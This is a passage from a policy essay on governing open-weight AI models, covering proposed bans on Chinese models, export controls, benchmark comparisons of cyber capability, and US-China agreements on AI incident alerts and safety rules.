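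The harm a ban does to businesses depends on how many models it covers. CEPA's *The AI Kill Switch* cites venture capitalists' estimate that as many as 80% of American AI start-ups rely on Chinese open models, which account for 17.1% of global downloads, compared with 15.8% for American ones. The 80% is a guess, but a ban on all Chinese models would clearly hurt many businesses. A ban on one model that had failed a published test would hurt far fewer. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that the American government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems in the autumn of 2026, after Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 to its cloud customers.

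Export controls run into a similar limit. A government can give orders to a developer in its own country before the weights are published, as the Commerce Department did in June when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Once the weights are published, the developer no longer controls who gets them, so the chokepoints Khawam has in mind would have to be elsewhere, probably in the chips and rented computers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that an earlier American export rule exempted published weights.

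Z.AI released GLM-5.2 one day after the June order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, but the model was much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. For a short time, the order therefore withheld an ability that GLM-5.2 could not match from both attackers and defenders.

### Cooperation with China

MacCarthy accepts that a ban would be hard to enforce on companies and computers abroad, and sees cooperation with China as the answer. In August, Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese developers were still releasing open models, even though observers had predicted since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 that the Chinese government would make them stop.

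The US and Chinese governments have made some general commitments. In July 2026, they and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies signed a statement supporting open-source AI with "strong security assurance" (The News International, *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, 2026). In September, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). ABC News reported that they also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

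The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants the US and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their AI models. In mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but did not explain how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

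An alert about an open model would be most valuable between the model's launch and the publication of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 four days before its weights were due. With a working channel and an agreed danger level, officials could have asked Moonshot for more time if the results had been worse. Such a request would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor unless the danger level had already been agreed.

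MacCarthy proposes giving the United States more bargaining power by requiring every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with its safety rules before entering the American market. This could influence Z.AI, which gives its weights away but charges for its hosted service. The requirement would give the United States no leverage over a developer that doesn't want American customers.
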